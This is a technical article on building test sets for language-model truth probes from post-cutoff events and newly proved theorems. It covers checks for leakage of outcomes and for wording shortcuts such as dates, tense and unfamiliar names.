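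The training split did not go through the date search, which would have cost too much. A tester who takes statements from it should run that search first, or some of the supposedly later events will predate the cutoff. Wrong answers are a smaller problem, since a model that could read the source articles agreed with 95% of the recorded answers. Even if the other 5% were all random labelling errors, an AUROC of 0.62 on a balanced test set would fall only to about 0.61.

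### What a market archive provides

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, assembled an archive from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Their pool contains 7,913 markets, of which 3,427 resolved to Yes or No. Each resolved market supplies an outcome and the price at a chosen past date. They also provide a frozen copy of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, covering January 2024 to January 2026. Users can search this copy up to any date.

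Setting that date to a model's training cutoff gives the crowd forecast at the cutoff and a rough picture of opinion at the time. This works only for markets that were already open. If a market opened later, even its first price may reflect news from after the cutoff.

The test set that Ye and colleagues drew from this pool suits their purpose better than a test of truth probes. They wanted to know whether reading old posts helps a model forecast, so they used an automated check to keep only markets where the posts strongly supported the eventual outcome. People discussing these events tended to be right, so anyone testing a probe would have to search the full pool for markets where most people were wrong.

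Ye and colleagues also had to deal with a lopsided base rate, since 83% of the resolved markets ended in No and a probe that called everything false would have been right 83% of the time. They selected 106 Yes and 110 No markets. This fixes accuracy but distorts calibration. If a tester keeps a share a of the true statements and a share b of the false ones, chosen at random, then statements to which the crowd gave a well-calibrated forecast q turn out true with frequency

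qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

In this case a = 106/576 = 0.184 and b = 110/2,851 = 0.039. Among the remaining events that the crowd put at 20%, about 54% would have come true, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look far too pessimistic. The tester can avoid this by including every statement with its negation. Exactly half of the statements are then true, the tester discards no events, and a forecast of 0.2 for a statement becomes 0.8 for its negation.

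### Open questions with a consensus

Researchers can strongly agree on the likely answer to an open question long before anyone settles it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and decades of work had produced only slightly faster ones. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method can lower the exponent, so none runs in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis is the same claim about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network.

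Computer scientists used the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses as standard assumptions for showing that other problems were hard. *Consequences of APSP, triangle detection, and 3SUM hardness* (2020) calls the 3SUM hypothesis "widely believed". In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying method and verified the main results in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

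For a model trained before the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, "No algorithm solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0" is a false statement that the experts in its training data believed. A probe that follows consensus should score it high. The same is true of the APSP hypothesis and several related ones, but the same method refuted them all, so together they provide little more evidence than one alone.

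The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, sets out arguments against it but concedes that it is "commonly believed to be true". *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) answers such doubts, so the training data contain both sides, though most opinion favors the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the conclusion surprised no one in the field. A high score for the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or consensus.

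The date of the proof, however, was a surprise. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before it appeared. "Someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027" was a true statement that most forecasters would have rejected. A tester needs to record opinion about the exact statement in the test set, since opinion about the general topic may suggest the opposite answer.

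Experts lean neither way on some open questions. In August 2026, Trefethen wrote that no one could predict how the Navier–Stokes problem would end. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI released a solution to the problem the following month. A probe can't follow expert consensus on such questions, but they are harder to identify because a tester has to show that opinion was divided.

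### Why mathematical statements need separate treatment

The limit on predicting events comes from missing information. Theorems proved after the cutoff follow from axioms already in the training data, so this limit does not rule out a perfect score on them.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, while a model such as Llama-3.1-8B processes each token in 32 layers, so its activations are very unlikely to contain the result of such a derivation. If a probe gives the Riemann hypothesis a high score, the more likely reasons are opinions in the training data and indirect evidence. For example, Trefethen notes that mathematicians have computed more than 12 trillion zeros and found that they lie where the hypothesis places them.

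Testers should report mathematical statements separately from statements about events. Accuracy high enough to suggest leakage on uncertain events is possible on theorems without leakage, because theorems follow from premises the model already has. A low score on events may mean that the information needed to predict them did not exist yet, while a low score on theorems means that the model did not work out the conclusion from those premises.

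Mathematical statements can also have an unusually exact wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, more than a year before the proof. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both Alpöge's statement and his proof within a day of the release. English versions of mathematical statements need similar care. For 3SUM, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's improvement from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, and they warn that the hidden constants are enormous. Their result therefore does not support the statement "There is a faster practical method for 3SUM."

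The training data also contain many results of the form "if the 3SUM hypothesis holds, this problem takes quadratic time". Fischer (2026) explains in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the reductions behind these results remain correct but no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. Dropping the "if" clause would leave a statement that nobody can label. For example, nobody yet knows whether a computer can check n points in a plane for three on a common line in substantially fewer than n² steps.

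### From a question to test statements

The OpenForesight question about Ukraine's prime minister can serve as an example, for a model whose training data ended in December 2024.

The first task is to fix the date and the resolution source. The question's date, 17 July 2025, is the day of the vote, which the question's author found in a report on the result. A date chosen by a rule, such as the last day of the month, reveals less, and the parliament's records can remain the source. Naming the source also prevents disputes about timing. For example, Alpöge released his proof on 20 November and the Lean communities certified it on 21 November, so whether the Riemann hypothesis "was proved by 20 November 2026" depends on whether the release or the certification counts.

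The next step is to write the statement, "Yulia Svyrydenko was prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025", and its negation, which replaces "was" with "was not". The past tense and fixed date give each sentence a definite true or false label.

The matched alternative should name someone who could plausibly have held the post and was about as prominent as the actual holder before the cutoff. Mykhailo Fedorov is a reasonable choice, since he and Svyrydenko were both deputy prime ministers at the end of 2024. Denys Shmyhal would be a poor match because he was prime minister at the time, so a probe that compares statements with stored answers would favour him. Statements about people who have since left office are worth including as a separate group.

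The last column of the table shows where the crowd forecast goes. The figures are invented.

| Statement | Label | Crowd forecast at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko was prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025. | True | 0.06 |
| Yulia Svyrydenko was not prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025. | False | 0.94 |
| Mykhailo Fedorov was prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025. | False | 0.04 |
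| Mykhailo Fedorov was not prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025. | True | 0.96 |

Half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones are true, so the word "not" doesn't predict the label. Each name appears in one true statement and one false one. But all four labels depend on the same political decision, so the tester should count them as one event when estimating how certain a result is.

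The forecast for a negation is 1 minus the forecast for the statement. If nobody ran a market or a tournament on the question before the cutoff, the tester should leave the forecast column empty instead of filling in a later price. The choice of names can also distort the comparison with the crowd. A set built from news reports always includes the winner, however unlikely that person once seemed, so outsiders who won are over-represented and the crowd looks worse than it was. The tester can remove this bias by listing the candidates from sources available at the cutoff, before looking at the result.

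### Wording that gives the outcome away

The phrase "the new prime minister" in the original question reveals that Shmyhal lost the post. This is harmless if the only task is to name his successor. But if the same prompt also contains "Denys Shmyhal was prime minister of Ukraine on 31 July 2025", a model could infer the answer from the wording. One of OpenForesight's test questions is about the name the new pope will take "upon his election on May 8, 2025", which reveals to a model with a 2024 cutoff that a new pope was elected, and on which day.

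Some leaks survive automatic filtering. One of the sample questions that Chandak and colleagues print in shortened form is which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025. Its background mentions that South Africa, the correct answer, holds the G20 presidency. Another is which country will host the COP30 climate conference, also in November 2025. Its source article appeared by April 2025, so the article could only have reported the planned host.

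Unusual precision can also reveal which statement is true. "An algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time" is almost certain to look true to an attentive reader, because nobody would invent that exponent. Changing the exponent to 1.5 doesn't produce a usable false statement, since no one has proved or refuted that bound. A better pair is "For some fixed ε above 0, an algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^(2−ε)) time" and its negation. Similarly, a true statement about an event, if copied from a news report, may contain a street name or an exact vote count that the false version lacks, so both versions should have the same level of detail.

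The safest method is to write one template and apply it to every case of the same kind, whether or not anything happened. For heads of government, that means asking about every country in a region on 31 July 2025, so that neither the date nor the choice of country suggests a change. However, most countries keep the same leader from one month to the next, so most of the statements match what the model already stores. A tester therefore needs a long list of countries and dates to collect enough changes, and should report the unchanged cases separately.

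## Checking that the model could not have learned the outcome

If a model's training data included the outcome, the statement is already a settled fact for that model. A high score could then reflect either truth or consensus, however carefully the statement is worded. A few leaked outcomes can also raise a score without taking it past the information limit. A tester has to check the dates of the training data, the model's answers when asked about the outcomes, the text in the prompt and how the statements were selected.

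### When the training data ended

The obvious starting point is the developer's documented training cutoff. Developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The paper describes a test of a version of GPT-4o with a documented cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model reported no meeting. When the prompt said that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November, although the meeting was not announced until 8 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

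The documented cutoff date may also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, and some of this data may date from after the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the same cutoff to the pretraining and fine-tuning data. With an open model, a tester can also probe the base version, which has not been fine-tuned. If the probe does better on post-cutoff statements in the chat version than in the base version, later fine-tuning data is one possible reason.

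Models also know much less about some periods before the cutoff than about others. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates when answer quality dropped sharply. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI gives the cutoff as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the documented cutoff of January 2025. Separate training stages with different end dates could explain this pattern.

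The effective cutoff can also differ by topic. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the public pretraining data of the model OLMo-2 for documents from the committee that sets US interest rates. The latest ones dated from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a method that testers can use when the data are not public. The tester compares how well the model predicts versions of the same text from different months, and takes the month of the version it predicts best as the effective cutoff.

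Testers should select statements that resolve after the latest plausible cutoff, even if the model's effective cutoff is earlier. An early effective cutoff means that the model knows little about later events on average, but a single training article from June 2024 is enough to reveal an outcome. Testers should use the effective cutoff to judge how much background the model has on a topic.

A buffer period after the documented date adds protection. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. *ScienceMeter* (2025) uses three, so its new papers for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a documented cutoff of December 2023, begin in March 2024. The release date is the strictest choice, because an open model's weights cannot change once people have downloaded them. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, so this rule would allow statements about the US election that November but exclude Keir Starmer's appointment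 as British prime minister earlier in July.

All these date checks work the same way for probes as for forecasts, because they concern the model, not the method of reading it.

### Asking the model what it knows

A tester can also question the model directly. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, because they needed false claims that GPT-4o-mini (cutoff October 2023) had no specific knowledge of.

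In the first stage, they asked the model about 20 events. It had to say when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it and which facts it could recall. They kept the eight events that the model placed after its cutoff, with no facts and the lowest possible confidence. In the second stage, the model judged 800 AI-generated false claims about these eight events and named the basis for each verdict:

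| Basis the model reported | Claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

A model can have grounds for judging many claims about an event even if its training data does not cover that event. The share of claims with no such grounds ranged from 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum to 63% for another event. For example, a model can reject a claim that the Forum implants microchips in people without any news from the 2024 meeting.

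Guo and colleagues had the model rate the believability of 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones, and its ratings separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. On a seven-point scale, the true claims averaged 1.27 points higher than the false claims that the model could judge from general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than the false claims it had no basis for judging. A truth probe could reach a similar AUROC without any leakage if the false statements are less plausible than the true ones.

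Both stages rely on the model's own reports, which can be wrong. One of the eight events is Project 2025, a plan for a future conservative US administration. The model placed it after its training cutoff, but the Heritage Foundation set up the project in 2022, according to the paper's own list of true claims.

Models can also fail to mention things they know. *ViAdminShift* (2026) finds that most models that know the new map from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform still give the old one when a question does not mention the reform. A tester should therefore ask about each event in several ways, including at least one that names it.

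Asking the model whether it knows an outcome is a weaker check for a probe than for a forecast. Knowledge of the outcome can improve a forecast only if it affects the model's answer, but a probe reads activations, which may contain information that the model does not report. The tester should drop a statement if the model describes its outcome correctly, but the model's denial that it knows the outcome is not enough reason to keep the statement.

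Statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data do not solve this problem. Arunkumar and colleagues tried scores based on how well a model predicts a document's least likely words. The scores mostly reflected the document's period and type, and did not show whether the model had seen it.

### Retrieved text in the prompt

Many forecasting systems search the web before answering, which can reveal the outcome even if it was not in the model's training data. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measure this leakage in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They split the model's written explanation into single claims and establish when each became public. They then estimate each claim's influence by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims and averaging the change in its prediction when that claim is added. Their leakage measure is the share of total influence from claims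 that were not yet public on the forecast date. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the second was not yet public, the measure is 0.1/0.5 = 20%.

They tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after all the models' cutoffs. Without search, the measure was between 0.2% and 0.6%. With a search limited to pages from before the forecast date, it rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models could not have memorised the outcomes, so the later information came from the retrieved pages. Search engines can return pages that publishers have since updated, and they can also rank old pages using later information. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics.

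A probe gives no explanation to split into claims. If the prompt includes retrieved text, a tester can instead remove sentences from it, see which removals change the probe's score, and check the dates of those sentences. Leaving retrieved text out and inspecting the complete prompt for anything else added is simpler. For example, the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, after the model's November 2024 cutoff.

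### Outcomes that follow from the selection of questions

Paleka and colleagues use the term logical leakage for cases in which the selection of a question reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a tester collecting resolved questions in 2025 included this one. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Anyone who knows when the tester collected the questions can therefore work out that the answer is "no", even without knowing that she died in 2022. Paleka and colleagues found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

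Selecting statements that have already resolved distorts the test set, even though the activations on a single statement may hold no information about when the tester made the selection. A statement of the form "Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036" can have resolved by 2025 only if it is true. A probe that happens to give high scores to distant deadlines will therefore look accurate, and a probe trained on resolved outcomes can learn to associate distant deadlines with truth. Testers can avoid this by keeping only statements for which either outcome could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

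A related problem is that questions written from news reports can reflect hindsight. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions. A text-only baseline, which uses the words but not the activations, can reveal such patterns in a probe's test set.

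### Why lower accuracy after the cutoff does not prove leakage

A common test for leakage compares a model's performance on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, testers conclude that it memorised some answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a version of this test where memorisation was impossible. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. They scored each forecast by how much lower its squared error was than a crowd forecast's.

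Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, because what a model legitimately learned in training is less useful for questions further from its cutoff. Training data that ends in December includes the candidates, polls and prices that matter for a question about January, but much of this is out of date by the following autumn. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

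Recency and leakage both depend on the same cutoff, so scores alone cannot separate them. Let m be the model's average squared error on questions from before the cutoff, m₀ the error it would have made with legitimate knowledge alone, and L the reduction due to leakage:

m = m₀ − L

The tester observes only m. Suppose m is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 afterwards. The difference could be entirely due to recency, in which case m₀ = 0.15 and L = 0. But m₀ could also be 0.20 with L = 0.05, or 0.30 with L = 0.15. In principle, L could be anything up to 0.85, and testing more questions would not narrow this range. Equal errors before and after the cutoff would not rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder.

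The same argument applies to a probe's squared error. If the error is higher on statements about later months, the model may have less evidence relevant to them, so the increase does not show that earlier outcomes leaked.

### How partial leakage affects a score

Even a faint trace of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves an honest forecast P₀ part of the way towards the outcome Y, by a fraction w:

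P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY

The remaining error is (1 − w)(P₀ − Y). If b = (P₀ − Y)² is the honest squared error, the new one is (1 − w)²b, so the improvement is

b − (1 − w)²b = b · w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, this is 0.75b, so moving the forecast halfway to the outcome gives 75% of the improvement from full memorisation. For example, if the honest forecast was 0.2 and the event happened, the honest squared error is 0.64. Moving halfway gives a forecast of 0.6 and an error of 0.16, an improvement of 0.48. If the honest forecast was 0.9, moving halfway improves the score by only 0.0075.

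Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes, which also best distinguish truth from consensus. A few leaked upsets could make a probe that follows public opinion appear to follow the truth. The formula applies to a probe only if its scores behave like probabilities and leakage moves them towards the outcome.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by continuing the training of two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on nearly identical text. One copy's documents stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, and the other's left them out. They varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. The difference in squared error between the copies rose from about zero with no documents to 0.063 with 64. The formula's predictions fell within the error margins for four of five difficulty groups at 16 documents and three at 64. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

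### Two ways to measure leakage

One remedy is to look for a sudden rise in error at a known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorisation of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests leakage. In the experiment with two copies, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.052 in the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. The true average improvement was 0.024. The first copy's jump was larger than this partly because 83% of the stated outcomes were "no", so it learned to lean towards "no" and its later forecasts got worse. Among released models, they found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

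The other remedy compares the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. If both have the same recency effect, subtracting the second model's change in error across the cutoff from the first's leaves the part due to leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that can illustrate the calculation. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff is around the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

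| | Late 2024 | After both cutoffs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 | 0.006 |

The estimated leakage is 0.094 − 0.006 = 0.088. This figure is rough because a proper estimate also requires the same mix of questions in both periods and evidence that the two models have similar recency effects. A weak comparison model, whose performance hardly depends on recency, makes leakage look larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison for a Qwen model, the estimate rose to 0.055, although they had found no significant leakage with a better-matched model.

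Both methods work with any error measure that has a fixed range, so a tester can use the squared error of probe scores. With matched pairs, the tester can replace AUROC, which is not an average over single statements, with the share of pairs in which the false statement scores higher. To compare models, the tester must train a separate probe for each one, because activations from different models are not interchangeable, and must use the same training statements and the same rule for choosing a layer.

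The jump method has another weakness for probes, which is that a probe's error could jump without any leakage. Chat models may begin refusing questions abruptly around the cutoff, and an upcoming refusal could affect the probe's score. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% across event dates only a few weeks apart. Activations that encode how recent a text is could also make the error jump. Using a base model avoids most refusals, but its activations could still encode recency.

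Small test sets limit both methods. In Zhang and Stadie's comparisons of several leading models at their cutoffs, the smallest jumps they could reliably detect were between 0.05 and 0.11, so a result of "no significant leakage" does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

### Telling a model to ignore later knowledge

Telling a model to forget old events does not reliably make them usable as test cases. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events they could have read about and events they could not. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics.

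Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. For models trained specifically for reasoning, 98.8% of explanations contained no later information, but the remaining gap was larger than for the other models (0.097 compared with 0.067).

Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their assigned cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% on questions where the event after the cutoff was only a cause of the usual answer. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%.

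These instructions are even less suitable for testing truth probes, because they change the prompt but not the weights. The model's activations can still contain the outcome when its answer does not.

### Models trained only on old text

A more reliable approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can then test statements about decades of later events without waiting for the outcomes.

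Text dated before a cutoff can still contain later information. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps and web addresses, and limited the answers in the fine-tuning data to words from the historical source texts plus a short list of function words. The model still had some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that the archive had dated by their first year of publication, so volumes from after 1913 passed the date filter.

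Such leaks were rare. One fine-tuned version correctly described and dated 0.1% of 1,168 events from after the cutoff. But it did so for only 6.2% of 576 earlier events, so the leak rate is low partly because the model recalls little. For the same reason, a truth probe's failure on later events in this model would be weak evidence about probes in more capable ones. A tester should first confirm that the probe works on facts from before 1913, written in the English of that period.

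A clean model's score on the same statements is also a better baseline than an AUROC of 0.5, because associations with dates and periods can move a score in either direction. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. The ChronoGPT version with a 2011 cutoff had an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, while other models without access to the answers scored below 0.5.

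Six of seven modern models significantly outperformed a reference that used, for each date, a version of ChronoGPT from before the outcome. None clearly outperformed the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, a small model whose data covered the whole period. Comparisons among ChronoGPT versions were too imprecise to show whether these small models remembered the outcomes. A tester who uses them as clean controls for a larger model's probe should compare how scores change across the cutoff, since a difference in overall scores may only reflect the larger model's ability.

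## Controlling for dates, tense and unfamiliar names

If no outcome has leaked and a truth probe scores settled facts near 0 or 1 but most post-cutoff statements near 0.5, the difference may reflect the wording of the statements rather than the limits of the model's knowledge. Post-cutoff statements mention later years, often use the future tense and contain names that rarely or never appeared in the training data. These features are enough to sort the statements without any access to the model. A probe trained directly to separate the two groups may also rely on them, however accurate it is.

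Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in an activation into two parts. Question-side information, such as the topic and format of the question, is the same for every model. Model-side information, such as whether this model has learned the answer, is not. Probes that predict wrong answers can use both, and Seo and colleagues estimate the model's share by subtraction:

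A(model side) ≈ A(both) − A(question side)

Here A is the accuracy or AUROC of a probe with access to that information. The question side can contribute a lot. In one dataset, Llama-3-8B's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so a probe could do well just by recognising the subject. A text-only baseline gives a rough estimate of the last term.

Research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, shows what can happen without this subtraction. One popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages about events after the start of 2023 as texts outside the training data. The best published method detected 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*,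 detected 94.7% at the same error rate with a classifier that used only the words in the texts, without running a model on them.

Deleting the years or choosing events close to the cutoff reduces this problem but does not remove it. Das and colleagues also compared research papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term linked to a conference deadline. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a word-based method detected 2.7% of the February papers, and the best method that used a model detected 2.5%.

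### What the probes in ConfabQA read

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduces ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it and 488 are about later events. One of the obscure facts is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts and 19% of those about later events.

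Including the obscure questions makes a question's date less useful for predicting whether the model answers correctly. Without them, a rule that predicts a correct answer for every pre-cutoff question and a failure for every later one would be right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for always predicting failure. With them, the date rule is right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting failure.

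The paper compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the activations. One used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in a question and how rare it is in the others. Another used simple features such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The third added the domain to these features, and the fourth also added the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff). The table gives the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B. The paper left the category out of the comparison when the task was to predict the date, because the category was then the answer.

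| What the probe predicts | Most common label | Best classifier without activations | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, pre-cutoff only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
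| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The correctness probe for pre-cutoff questions scores 32 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but nearly all of that gain can be obtained from the question alone.

The refusal probe adds more, but it does not measure what the model knows. The model failed on two thirds of the obscure questions and never declined one, so the date, rather than the lack of an answer, seems to trigger refusal. The paper also reports which next tokens the probe's direction favours, found by passing its weights through the model's output layer. The top ten were all versions of "as", and nearly every refusal opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe therefore detects the opening that the model is about to write.

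Experiments on the activations support this. The paper took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the activations towards refusal. With a push about as large as the activation, 97% of the new answers began with a typical refusal opening, but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing any activations, produced a similar share of refusals (37%). A strong push in the opposite direction on 30 refused questions turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

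Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the wording alone predicted refusal with 93.6% accuracy and the probe added only 2.2 points. On two ordinary trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, its correctness probe beat the best text-only baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's margin remained without the refusals, so correctness probes do sometimes detect more than the question's wording. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B's margin on PopQA was only 6 points. The paper suggests that Llama's additional training in declining questions it would get wrong may explain it.

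ConfabQA has several weaknesses. The experiments cover only models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Nobody had verified the reference answers to 400 of the 488 post-cutoff questions, and an automated check later flagged 22 of these questions as having wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous. According to the dataset's dates, 107 post-cutoff questions have answers from before the stated cutoff, although some of those dates are wrong. Near-duplicate questions could appear in both the training and test folds.

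The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on the grader and the baseline. When a stricter AI grader with web search relabelled Qwen's answers, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The evidence that the date is easy to read from the text is much stronger than the evidence that the activations contain little information about correctness.

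### Unfamiliar names and recent training

Replacing the year does not help if the names are also new. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in Memory*, 2025) show that one can tell from a model's activations whether it has encountered a name in training, and roughly when. They took facts about 16,000 historical people, replaced each person's name with a random string of letters and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each.

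Afterwards, they asked the model a question about each invented name and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lined up along one direction in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names that the probe had not seen in training. The signal disappeared when they trained the model on all the groups mixed together from the start.

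Names the model had never seen were at one end of this direction, and the most recently trained names were at the other. A direction calculated only from the difference between seen and unseen names also put the groups in the right order. Retraining the model on an earlier group moved that group to the recent end, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further toward that end. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, a probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

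A score based on this direction would measure how familiar a name is, not whether the model has grounds to judge the claim. It could easily be mistaken for a measure of uncertainty, because it would be low for unseen names and rise with the amount of training on a name. For a model with a cutoff in December 2024, "The coin toss before the Super Bowl of February 2025 came up heads" contains no new name, yet the model has no grounds for an answer. Conversely, the claim that a newly appointed minister is 150 years old is plainly false, even if the minister's name is new. Testers use statements about invented places as examples of unsupported statements, but these have the same weakness because their names are always unfamiliar.

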